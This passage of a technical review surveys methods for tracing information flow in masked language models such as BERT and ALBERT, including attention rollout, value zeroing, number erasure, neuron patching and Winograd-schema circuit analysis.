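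Both methods detect the backward relay from "worms" to "catch" to the mask, which the layer 2 weights alone don't show. But neither method uses the value vectors, so the scores would still be 0.16 and 0.4 even if "catch" had copied nothing useful from "worms".

To check the scores, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer bidirectional model to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain almost disappeared in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that they tested on film review sentiment. There, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer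 Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes them for not using a benchmark with independent labels for which words are relevant.

Abnar and Zuidema illustrated the methods on BERT with two sentences, including "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book". In both, the people the pronoun could refer to come before the mask, so information from the main clues flows forward. They also warned against applying the methods unchanged to causal decoders. Every position in a decoder can attend to the first few tokens and few can attend to the last, so both scores favor the beginning of the text. Raw rollout scores from BERT and GPT-2 would therefore differ in direction even if the two models used their available context in the same way.

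### Influence patterns

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, followed gradients instead of attention weights. A gradient measures how much a small change at one point in the network affects another point. Multiplying the gradients along a path therefore gives the sensitivity of the output to the input by that path. For a pattern $\pi$, a sequence of points $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots$ running from an input word to the output, they define the influence as

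$$I(x, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_z \left[ \prod_k \frac{\partial \pi_k(z)}{\partial \pi_{k-1}(z)} \right]$$

The average is over inputs $z$ on a straight line between the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a word with no information, and the embedding of the actual word. The output is the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one, such as "is" and "are". A pattern can specify only some of the points on a path, in which case it covers every path through those points.

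There are far too many paths to check, so the method builds up a pattern one layer at a time, adding the position that preserves the most influence. It then attributes each step between layers to either a particular attention head or the residual stream. Across all tasks, the residual stream accounted for 75.4 percent of these steps. In a typical sentence about farmers, information about whether the subject was singular or plural stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where one head moved it forward to the masked verb.

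In one example from Lu and colleagues, "the farmers that the assistant loves [MASK] old", the strongest path from "that" goes back to "farmers" near the top of the network, then forward to the mask. When the subject is the singular "farmer", the influence of "that" goes straight to the mask, as if BERT were treating it as a singular pronoun. The plural case would show an earlier word affecting a later one through a backward step, but the evidence is a few diagrams, and they acknowledge that their linguistic interpretations need more quantitative support.

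Their sentiment examples involve backward flow for a simpler reason. The fine-tuned model predicts sentiment at the classification token, which comes first, so any information it uses from the review has to move backward. This is true of any BERT classifier that predicts from that token, and no experiment is needed to show it. In "not bad", the path from "bad" interacts with "not" inside the network, whereas in "not good" the two words contribute separately.

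To test the patterns, they kept only the positions on the helpful paths in each layer and set everything else to zero. The reduced model scored between 96 and 100 percent on seven tasks, compared with 47 to 65 percent when they chose the positions by attention weight. The gap is impressive, but the test favors the method because the search uses the right answer to keep only the words that push towards it. The ablation therefore also removes whatever had been misleading the model. On one pronoun task the reduced model scored 99 percent and the full model 73 percent, but a faithful account of the full model should not outscore it. When they kept single heads and residual connections instead of whole positions, accuracy fell to between 56 and 89 percent.

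### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, returned to single layers but changed what the heads carry. To find out how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, they set the value vectors of $j$ to zero in every head of one layer. They leave the attention weights alone, recompute the layer's output at $i$, and compare it with the original:

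$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the contribution of $j$. A score of zero means the output vector's direction did not change. Because the attention weights stay fixed, removing one word's contribution does not increase the attention to the others, as blocking the connection would. The score also accounts for the feed-forward network and normalization, which rollout leaves out. However, zero may still be an unnatural value for the removed contribution, and a change in a vector need not affect the prediction.

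They gathered 4,276 sentences in which one word, the cue, determines which of two forms is grammatical. They used half only for fine-tuning and tested the measure on the other 2,138. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share of the total score than the other measures of mixing did, while raw attention did worse than random numbers. In layers where value zeroing scored the cue higher, a small classifier also tended to distinguish singular from plural more easily at the mask (a correlation of 0.65). For the third test, they combined the scores across layers by rollout and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. Value zeroing was the best method available, but it predicted which words BERT needed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.26 in the pre-trained model and 0.31 after fine-tuning. Attention rollout, which had reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, scored −0.10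 and −0.07.

The choice of sentences is firmer evidence about direction than the scores are. Two of the five groups put the cue after the mask, as in "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", where BERT must choose between "this" and "these". Only "museums" shows that the answer is plural, so a model cannot reliably get these sentences right without backward flow. Mohebbi and colleagues picked groups on which such models were already known to do well, and BERT scored 96 percent across the five groups. But they averaged the value zeroing results over all five, so the averages do not show in which layers the information moved back.

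Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used value zeroing to compare BERT with GPT-2. They took short biographies that mention a person's gender several times, through names, pronouns and words like "actor", and had each model predict the last pronoun. By this measure, BERT drew most on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. A form of activation patching gave the same result. For this test, they switched the gender of every cue in a second version of the text, copied the value vector of one cue at a time from that version into the original run, and measured how much the correct pronoun's probability fell.

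All of the cues come before the pronoun, so this experiment doesn't test backward flow to the mask. Backward flow may still have affected the result, because in BERT the first cue's vector can contain information from later cues. The second version switched all of the cues, so patching the first one in a middle layer may also have carried over information about the others. BERT's preference for the first cue could mean that it relies on the person's name, or that it stores at that position what the whole biography implies about gender.

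### How token identity fades and returns

These measures trace which positions exchange information. In 2019, Voita, Sennrich and Titov instead examined what each position's vector contains as it moves up through the layers, in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer transformers for next-word prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same text, architecture and starting weights. This removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between BERT and GPT.

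They measured how much a vector at a given layer reveals about the token at that position. Using millions of occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they grouped the vectors into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$:

$$I(T; C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c) \log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This is zero if knowing the cluster doesn't help to guess the token, and highest if the cluster determines the token.

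In the next-word model, information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer, as the vector turned into a prediction of the following word. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues describe the fall and recovery as stages of encoding the context and reconstructing the token. They got a very similar curve by checking whether a vector's nearest neighbors came from the same word. When they replaced an input token with a random one, as masked training sometimes does, information about the random token faded and information about the original built up.

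The recovery suggests that other positions supply some of the lost information, although the token's identity may have been present throughout in a form that the clusters did not capture. Information about the neighboring tokens rose until the second layer and then declined, which is consistent with the model gathering context early.

The training task seems to be responsible for the masked model's recovery of token information, and bidirectional attention alone is not enough to produce it. The translation model's encoder also attends in both directions, but it slowly lost information about the token and never rebuilt it. Unlike that encoder, the masked model has to predict the token at each chosen position.

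The masked model also processed rare words differently. To measure a token's influence, Voita and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to it in one layer. Rare tokens had an extreme influence throughout the next-word model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. This extreme influence disappeared when they retrained the next-word and translation models with 10 percent of the input tokens replaced at random. They conclude that training on corrupted text keeps a model from relying on an unusual word before checking it against the context. They did not measure the influence on earlier and later words separately.

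### How later words revise earlier ones

Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, looked directly at what later words do to earlier ones. They gave bidirectional models a sentence one word at a time, rerunning the model from scratch on each longer fragment. If $s_j^i$ is the vector for word $j$ when the model can see the first $i$ words, the effect of the newest word is

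$$d_j^i = 1 - \cos\left(s_j^i, s_j^{i-1}\right)$$

In a causal decoder, adding a word never changes the vectors of earlier words. In BERT's last layer, adding the next word changed a word's vector by an average of 0.34 to 0.39, even in sentences without special ambiguity. Adding the word after that changed it by only about 0.1, and the effect generally kept shrinking with each further word.

They then used sentences that lead the reader towards one interpretation before a later word rules it out. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the grant at first seems to be what the professor noticed, but it is actually the subject of "gained". For comparison, they added "that" after "noticed", which prevents the misreading. As BERT read the ambiguous version, the vector for "noticed" was further from its final state than in the clear version. The difference almost vanished one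 word after "gained". At that point the vector for the first verb changed by about 0.15 on average, roughly three times the usual effect of a word at that distance. Sentences like "The dancer assigned the ballet achieved incredible success" gave similar results.

A simpler test used 281 compound nouns. For example, "This is the public" continued with either "service" or a comma. The second noun changed the vector for "public" by almost 0.41, more than the usual effect of a next word. The comma served as a control, because some of the change in any such experiment comes from a word no longer being the last one. BERT's successor RoBERTa showed the same patterns, but the changes were about half as large for the compounds and a third as large for the longer sentences.

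GPT-2 cannot revise its earlier vectors, so Madureira and colleagues compared its vectors for the ambiguous sentences with those for clear ones, after subtracting the difference caused by the extra words alone. The vectors differed in GPT-2's middle layers but were nearly the same in its last layer. In OPT, another causal decoder, the difference persisted through the last layer. A decoder with either pattern can still compute the right reading at "gained" or later, but it has to store the correction there.

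This experiment is an intervention, since the experimenters add a word and measure the effect on earlier positions. It shows that backward flow changes BERT's representations, and that the changes are larger when the added word requires a revised grammatical analysis. It is harder to tell whether anything depends on those changes. The experimenters also tested programs that use RoBERTa or a similar model to find each word's governor, and the changes in the model's representations closely matched changes in the program's analysis. But such a program decides whether one word governs another by comparing their vectors. Once "service" is added, the program can link "public" to it even if the vector for "public" has not changed, because "service" is now a possible governor.

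Other reasons for caution are that BERT rarely saw unfinished sentences in training, the two sets of longer sentences were small, and the results varied a lot from one sentence to another. Another test, on words like "can" that might be nouns or verbs, was inconclusive. Madureira and colleagues note that a better comparison would train the same architecture on the same data with and without the causal mask.

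### Two research communities

Many researchers who later looked for circuits knew little of this work. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) attribute this to a split between two communities that began in different fields. The older one, from computational linguistics, was publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and got its own track at the field's main conference in 2020. Clark and colleagues' study of BERT came from this community.

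The other community started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from the most popular method in vision at the time, which highlighted the pixels that seemed to matter most to a classification. The term first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. In 2021, after several of these researchers had moved to Anthropic, the group turned to language models and published Elhage and colleagues' framework. Looking for mechanisms had been new in vision, but in language it overlapped with the linguists' existing work.

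The communities also differed in their motives and in where they published. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research or even machine learning, and came to the subject because they worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where few of the linguists saw them. Their introductory guides often began their histories in 2021 or 2022, which left out most of the research on BERT. The linguists complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. One popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although language researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

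Saphra and Wiegreffe have a side in the dispute they describe, because Wiegreffe co-wrote the 2019 reply to Jain and Wallace. They do not claim that the methods were identical. Circuit researchers also publish attention patterns, but they more often confirm them with interventions. Under the strictest definition Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss, work is mechanistic only if it identifies causes inside the network, which would exclude Clark and colleagues' attention maps.

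The timing probably affected which models each group studied. The linguists built their methods while BERT was the leading model in their field. The newcomers arrived as GPT-3 was drawing attention to causal decoders, and they developed their tools for those models.

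## 2021 to 2023: causal experiments on agreement and pronouns

Language researchers also ran experiments that meet the strict definition, because they changed a masked language model's internal vectors and measured the effect on its predictions. Most of these experiments studied subject-verb agreement, where the right answer is easy to check. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", the verb has to be "goes" because it agrees with "boy", not "keys". English subjects usually come before their verbs, so the subject's number can reach the mask by forward steps alone. These experiments therefore show more about how to trace information through a bidirectional model than about whether it needs backward flow. In 2023, a study of ambiguous pronouns applied similar methods to sentences where the deciding word comes after the mask.

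### Erasing grammatical number

An early experiment used sentences like "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". To choose "is", a model has to treat the missing verb as outside the clause "the officers love". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) edited BERT's vector at the mask so that it wrongly represented the verb as inside the clause. They trained eight linear classifiers to separate words inside such clauses from words outside, then moved the vector to the "inside" side of all eight. When the two nouns differed in number, this raised the probability of the wrong verb form, originally 8 percent, by up to 14 percentage points. The edit had this effect only in layers 5 to 8, although classifiers could detect the clause boundary in every layer. So a model may not be using the information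 in a layer's vector even if a classifier can read it.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied this lesson to number itself. They trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural, removed the direction it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier could find the number. If $\theta$ is the direction a classifier uses and $r$ is the vector at some position, each round replaces $r$ with

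$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

They did this to the smaller BERT on sentences from Wikipedia, erasing grammatical number from one layer at a time, either at the subject noun or at the masked verb. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points. Layer 0 is the input embeddings.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the masked verb |
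|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

BERT depends on grammatical number information at the noun in the lower layers and at the mask in the upper ones, so the transfer happens in between. At layer 8, however, erasing it at either position did little harm. Other words may hold the information by then, or the noun and the mask may both hold it, so that each can make up for the loss of the other. Classifiers could find most of the number information at the mask by layer 7, so later layers must have restored it after the experimenters erased it there.

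BERT also seems to encode number differently in nouns and verbs. Removing the verb-number directions from the noun's representation had almost no effect, and neither did removing the noun-number directions from the masked verb's representation. BERT must therefore convert number from one encoding to the other between the noun and the verb.

To find the route, Lasri and colleagues cut attention links. They set the chosen weights to zero after the model had normalized them, so the remaining weights did not increase, as they would if the experimenters had blocked the attention scores. Cutting links in a single layer did almost nothing. Stopping the mask from attending to the noun over a range of layers lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while stopping every position from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reaches the mask through other words.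 (The second cut also stopped the noun from attending to itself, which may account for some of the damage.)

Those other words could be on either side of the noun or the mask. Information about the grammatical number of "boy" might move forward to "that" and then to the mask, but it might also move back to "The" first, or past the mask to "movies" and then back to the mask. The route through "The" is plausible because Clark and colleagues had found a BERT head that attends from determiners to their nouns. The cuts did not separate these routes, so they can't show whether backward steps contributed.

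The erasure method removed between 17 and 70 of the 768 dimensions at the noun, depending on the layer. *LEACE*, a 2023 paper on erasing a concept with smaller changes to the model's representations, raised the concern that such a large intervention causes collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that both mean projection and LEACE removed the target information more selectively. However, when Lasri and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control, accuracy fell by no more than one point in any layer above the embeddings. The number of dimensions removed is therefore unlikely to explain drops of 30 points.

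### Agreement neurons in two kinds of model

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared masked models with next-word models by changing individual neurons. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's output vector. The smaller BERT has 9,984 of them, 768 for each of its 12 layers and 768 for the embeddings. They took the method from Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*.

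For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars [MASK] it", the researchers calculated the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's, here "observe" to "observes". They then changed "doctor" to "doctors", recorded the neuron's new value, and put that value into a run on the original prompt. The neuron's effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{after}}}{y_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

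where $y$ is the ratio. If the swap raises it from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. The researchers averaged over up to 200 sentences for each grammatical structure in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. Next, they ranked the neurons and swapped more and more of them together, starting with the strongest. The table shows the percentage of neurons they had swapped when the combined effect peaked, for simple sentences like "The athlete investigates". GPT-2 and the multilingual XGLM are causal decoders.

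| Language | Single-language masked model | Multilingual BERT | GPT-2 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8 | 8.7 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| French | 10.6 | 29.8 | – | 24.0 |
| German | 8.7 | 6.7 | – | 18.0 |
| Dutch | 5.8 | 2.9 | – | 37.5 |
| Finnish | 4.8 | – | – | – |

Except for multilingual BERT in French, the masked models reached their peak with a smaller share of their neurons than the autoregressive models did. The 30 strongest neurons for agreement in one language overlapped significantly with those for another in the autoregressive model XGLM, but mostly not in multilingual BERT. In both kinds of model, the pattern of effects across layers depended on whether other words separated the subject from the verb.

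Mueller and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right may explain part of the contrast. Their comparison cannot test this, because the decoders also differed from the masked models in depth (24 layers versus 12), training data and task. The peaks are also hard to interpret. In multilingual BERT, changing the subject's number altered the ratio very little overall, yet swapping only the most helpful neurons produced an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues conclude that many neurons weakly oppose agreement and hide the effect of others that strongly favor it. But a few sentences with extreme ratios can dominate an average like this, and any selection of helpful neurons will tend to show a larger effect than the whole model, as happened with Lu and colleagues' influence patterns.

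Later research on decoders has weakened the idea that compact agreement circuits are special to masked models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that one attention head and 18 neurons carry the main agreement signal in pythia-1b, a billion-parameter causal decoder. They counted feed-forward neurons and measured their effects differently, so the 18 neurons can't be compared with the percentages in the table. The circuit also kept shrinking long after the model had learned agreement, so the amount of training could affect how compact a circuit looks.

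### A pronoun that depends on a later word

In "Paul tried to call George but [MASK] wasn't successful", the masked word should be "Paul". Replacing "successful" with "available" changes the answer to "George". The last word determines which name is correct but comes after both names and the mask, so its influence has to travel backward.

Such pairs come from Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues used them in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) to look for a circuit in ALBERT, a masked language model related to BERT. They assembled 200 pairs, 38 from the original Winograd Schema Challenge and 162 from WinoGrande, a larger crowdsourced collection. In every pair, the two candidates come first, then the mask, then the deciding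 word, or cue. The researchers adjusted the wording so that both sentences had the same number of tokens, and wrote four versions of each pair.

| Condition | First sentence | Ending of the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but [MASK] wasn't successful | wasn't available |
| Context and syntax | They tried to call George but [MASK] weren't successful | wasn't available |
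| Syntax | They tried to call George but [MASK] weren't [MASK] | wasn't [MASK] |
| Synonym | Paul tried to call George but [MASK] wasn't accessible | wasn't available |

In the syntax condition, the model can match "weren't" with "They" and "wasn't" with "George" without knowing anything about telephone calls. This is agreement again, but the noun is missing and the verb supplies the number. Because the verb comes after the mask, this condition also requires backward flow, unlike the earlier agreement experiments. In the synonym condition, the two endings point to the same person, so swapping them should change nothing.

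### Scoring the pairs

Yamakoshi and colleagues scored each pair in two ways. Let $R$ be the probability of "Paul" at the mask divided by the probability of "George". The strict measure requires the right name to win in both sentences:

$$R(\text{successful}) > 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(\text{available}) < 1$$

The weak measure requires only that $R(\text{successful}) > R(\text{available})$. Suppose $R$ is 3 for "successful" and 1.5 for "available". The model prefers Paul both times, so it fails the strict test, but it passes the weak one because the last word shifted its preference in the right direction.

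A model that ignores the cue scores zero on the strict measure, whereas one that guesses at random for each sentence would get a quarter of the pairs right, as Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, point out for paired scoring in general. Chance on the weak measure is 50 percent. These are some of the 2023 results, for models without any training on the task:

| Model | Context, strict (%) | Context, weak (%) | Syntax, strict (%) |
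|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 11.0 | 59.5 | 81.5 |
| BERT, larger version | 15.5 | 65.0 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 12.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| ALBERT, largest version | 31.5 | 81.5 | 88.5 |

GPT-4 scored 51.0 percent on the strict measure, or 67.3 percent when it reasoned step by step, while people scored 94.1 percent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since overtaken both kinds of model. GPT-4 also had an easier way to reach the answer, because it saw the whole sentence before a question about who the pronoun referred to and could therefore use the cue without any backward flow.

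ALBERT's 81.5 percent on the weak measure is good evidence that information moves backward and usually pushes the prediction in the right direction, but its strict score is only a little above random guessing. The researchers chose the largest ALBERT for their circuit analysis because it did best among the open models. It has 12 layers with 64 heads each, and all the layers share the same weights, so "head 8" refers to the same learned component in every layer.

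### Measuring an intervention with the odds ratio

The experiment is a form of activation patching that runs in both directions. The researchers replaced an activation from the "successful" sentence with the corresponding one from the "available" sentence, then did the reverse. Each time they compared the odds of the right name before and after:

$$E = \frac{y_{\text{pre}}}{y_{\text{post}}}, \qquad \log E = \log y_{\text{pre}} - \log y_{\text{post}}$$

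Here $y$ is the probability of the right name divided by that of the wrong one, and $E$ is an odds ratio. If the patch has no effect, $E$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A positive logarithm means the original activation was raising $y$, and a negative one means it was lowering $y$.

Suppose that after "successful" the model gives Paul a probability of 0.06 and George 0.02, so $y_{\text{pre}} = 3$. Replacing one head's output with its output from the other sentence changes both probabilities to 0.03. Then $y_{\text{post}} = 1$, $E = 3$ and $\log E \approx 1.10$. Now suppose that after "available" the model gives George 0.04 and Paul 0.02, so the odds are 2, and the reverse patch lowers them to 1.5. Then $E \approx 1.33$ and $\log E \approx 0.29$. The two logarithms average about 0.69, which corresponds to halving the odds.

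For comparison, replacing the cue word itself would lower the odds for Paul from 3 to 0.5, an odds ratio of 6 with a logarithm of about 1.79. The head in this example therefore accounts for a little under 40 percent of the possible change.

Mueller and colleagues define their effect as the same ratio minus 1. Taking the logarithm makes an average less sensitive to a few extreme sentences. However, the odds ratio doesn't reflect the names' absolute probabilities. Probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001 also give odds of 3, even though the model would hardly ever choose either name, and values this small may be mostly noise.

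### The route through ALBERT

ALBERT solved 63 of the 200 pairs under the strict measure in the context condition, and the main analysis covered only the 58 of those that it also solved in the syntax condition. The circuit behind correct answers is easier to study on pairs the model solves, but the results therefore describe ALBERT's successes on fewer than a third of the pairs. The layer-by-layer effects were similar for pairs it solved only under the weak measure.

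Yamakoshi and colleagues first swapped whole vectors, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, swapping the vector at the cue reversed the prediction, but this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps began to affect the prediction at layer 6 for the mask, layer 7 for other words in the sentence (in one example, these included "tried to call" and a comma), and layer 9 for the two names. None of the swaps had a significant effect in the synonym condition.

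They then looked at individual attention heads, where they could swap a head's output at a position or separately swap the value, key or query that went into it. Swapping the value at the cue tests whether the head carries information from the cue to other positions. Swapping the key at a name tests whether the cue has changed how strongly other positions attend to that name. The table lists five representative heads and the layers for which they reported significant effects.

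| Head | Apparent role | Site and layer of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Moves cue information to other words | Value at the cue, layer 6 |
| 8 | Moves cue information to other words | Value at the cue, layer 10 |
| 45 | Brings it to the names | Output at the names, layer 8 |
| 53 | Brings it to the names | Output at the names, layer 11 |
| 60 | Connects the mask to one of the names | Key at the names, layer 11 |

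In this account, heads 8 and 11 first copy information from "successful" or "available" to intermediate words, and heads 45 and 53 then move it to "Paul" and "George". This changes the names' keys, so the query from the mask matches one name better than the other. Head 60 attends from the mask to that name, and the model predicts it.

The names come before the cue, so information about the cue has to flow backward to reach them. The last step, from the names to the mask, runs forward. A researcher who looked only at this step would see the mask attend to an earlier word, as in a causal decoder, and miss the backward flow that determined which word it attended to. Heads that pick out a pronoun's referent also occur outside masked models. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes "Pronoun Selection" heads in a large language model, which attend to the possible referents of an upcoming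 pronoun.

The experiments tested each step in the five-head chain separately. For example, no path patching confirmed that head 45 reads what head 11 wrote. The layer order also rules out some links, since head 8 at layer 10 cannot supply head 45 at layer 8, and head 60 at layer 11 cannot use what head 53 writes in the same layer. Swaps at the mask mattered three layers before swaps at the names did, which suggests that some of the information reaches the mask without going through the names. The chain is best taken as a rough summary of the main information flow over many sentences.

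The circuit was also not especially small, since 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer and at one kind of position after correction for multiple tests. At a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), 11 remained. Among the other models, the larger RoBERTa showed a similar pattern across layers. The smaller models also moved information from the cue to the mask, but the additional flow into the names and other words appeared mainly in the larger ones.

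### A shorter route for agreement

In the syntax condition, the information took a more direct path. From about layer 7, swaps at the mask had a larger effect than swaps anywhere else, and the effects at other words were small. In the context condition, swaps at the names still had a larger effect than swaps at the mask at layer 11. When a sentence had both kinds of cue, swaps at the mask had the largest effect from the same layer as in the syntax condition.

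Some heads carried information in both the syntax and context conditions. In the example sentence, head 8 mostly moved information directly from the verb to the mask in the syntax condition, but in the context condition it also moved information to the comma. So the two routes differ partly in where and when they use a head, and less in which heads they use.

Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the model can use a verb's number directly, but has to combine a word like "successful" with other parts of the sentence before it can predict a name. The difference might also have a simpler cause. In their examples, the verb comes immediately after the mask and words like "successful" come later, so a head that attends to the next token could transfer the verb's number in one step. Clark and colleagues had found several such heads in BERT. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by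 putting other words between the mask and the verb and checking whether the route was still direct.

### Situation models or word associations

Yamakoshi and colleagues would expect the longer route if ALBERT builds a situation model, a representation of the people and events in a sentence that includes facts the text leaves out. For example, someone who tries to call might succeed or fail, and someone who receives a call might be available or busy. On this view, the model determines at the intermediate words what "successful" could apply to.

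Alternatively, ALBERT may rely on associations between words. One of the 200 pairs is "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until the [MASK] was empty", with "full" as the other ending. A model could get both right just by associating "bottle" with "empty" and "cup" with "full", without tracking which way the water went.

The synonym condition doesn't rule this out, because words with similar meanings usually have similar associations. If "accessible" and "available" were both linked to George, swapping them would have no effect either.

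A separate check predicted, for each cue, whichever of the two candidates had the more similar input embedding. This solved 15.5 or 16.5 percent of all 200 pairs, depending on the measure of similarity. It solved about the same share of the 63 pairs that ALBERT had solved, getting 9 or 10 right. If ALBERT had succeeded mainly because of these simple associations, the rate should have been higher among the pairs it solved.

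This makes the crudest shortcuts unlikely, but a model can learn associations that do not show up as similar input embeddings. Elazar and colleagues ran a tougher test on a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. They removed the two candidates from the text, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody could answer these reliably, and random guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. RoBERTa got 40 percent right on the original Winograd Schema Challenge and 31 percent on WinoGrande, so both collections contain clues unrelated to understanding the situation.

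They also tested the largest ALBERT without training it on the task. This time they masked the deciding word and replaced the pronoun with the right name. ALBERT solved 58 percent of pairs from the original challenge but only 21 percent from WinoGrande, which was below chance. Some of its success may therefore come from shortcuts, which are more common in the original challenge. The pairs that ALBERT solved in the circuit study could come disproportionately from that challenge.

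A good next test would be to swap the candidates' roles. With "from the cup into the bottle", a model that follows the event should reverse its answers, while one that links "bottle" with "empty" should not. Even a model that reverses its answers might be using a shallow rule, such as linking "successful" with whoever "tried". Yamakoshi and colleagues say it remains open whether ALBERT has a genuine situation model. The evidence for backward flow doesn't depend on this, because even a simple association with "successful" can affect the mask only if information about that word moves backward.

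### What swapping one head at a time can miss

Suppose two of ALBERT's heads copy the cue to the comma, and one copy is enough to keep the odds for Paul at 3. Swapping either head alone leaves the other carrying "successful", so the odds stay at 3 and $\log E$ is 0. Swapping both lowers the odds to 0.5 and gives the full odds ratio of 6. An experimenter who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

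Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge this and the opposite problem, that heads which work only in combination each appear to contribute separately. The 23 significant heads are therefore neither a complete list nor a minimal one. ALBERT's shared weights could make redundancy more common, since swapping head 8 in one layer doesn't prevent the identical head in the next layer from making a similar transfer.

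The researchers ran one broader test, swapping the outputs of all the heads in a layer and every layer below it. This largely reproduced the effects of swapping whole vectors, which supports the idea that attention brought the cue information to the names and the mask. The test does not show which heads could replace one another. ALBERT has 768 combinations of head and layer, which form 294,528 pairs, so even testing every pair at every position would be slow.

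*The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents that some backup heads in large language models become important only when other heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this response to find backup heads. In GPT-2 small, it removed more and more of the main heads for a task of choosing the right name, and looked for other heads that became more active. It then prevented those heads from responding, to check that the repair depended on them. The same procedure could be run on ALBERT, for instance by removing heads 45 and 53 and looking for others that begin to carry the cue back to the names.

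## 2023 to 2025: what training on masked words produces

The agreement and pronoun experiments on trained models partly showed how BERT and ALBERT reach an answer, but not why training on masked words would lead a network to work that way. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers approached that question by working out the best algorithm for filling gaps, by watching BERT's grammatical heads form during training, and by calculating how the training task changes the weights.

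### The best way to fill a gap

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, studied text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a list of rules, each with a probability, that split a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. The invented grammar below produces only three-word sentences. S is a sentence, N a noun, V a verb, NP a two-noun phrase and VP a verb with its object.

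| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP V | 0.5 |
| S → N VP | 0.5 |
| NP → N N | 1 |
| VP → V N | 1 |
| N → "fruit", "bat" or "flies" | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| V → "attracts" or "flies" | 0.6, 0.4 |

"Flies" is a verb in "fruit bat flies", which uses the first rule, and a noun in "fruit attracts flies", which uses the second.

The inside-outside algorithm, which dates from 1979, calculates two numbers for each possible phrase. The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the chance that a phrase of type $A$ produces exactly the words from $i$ to $j$. The outside probability $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the chance that the grammar produces all the other words in the sentence, with a phrase of type $A$ filling the space from $i$ to $j$. For a single word, the inside probability is just the probability of the rule. Longer phrases build on shorter ones:

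$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{i \le k < j} \; \sum_{B,C} \alpha(B,i,k)\, \alpha(C,k+1,j)\, \Pr[A \to BC]$$

The outside probabilities start from the whole sentence, where $\beta(S,1,L) = 1$ for a sentence of $L$ words, and work down:

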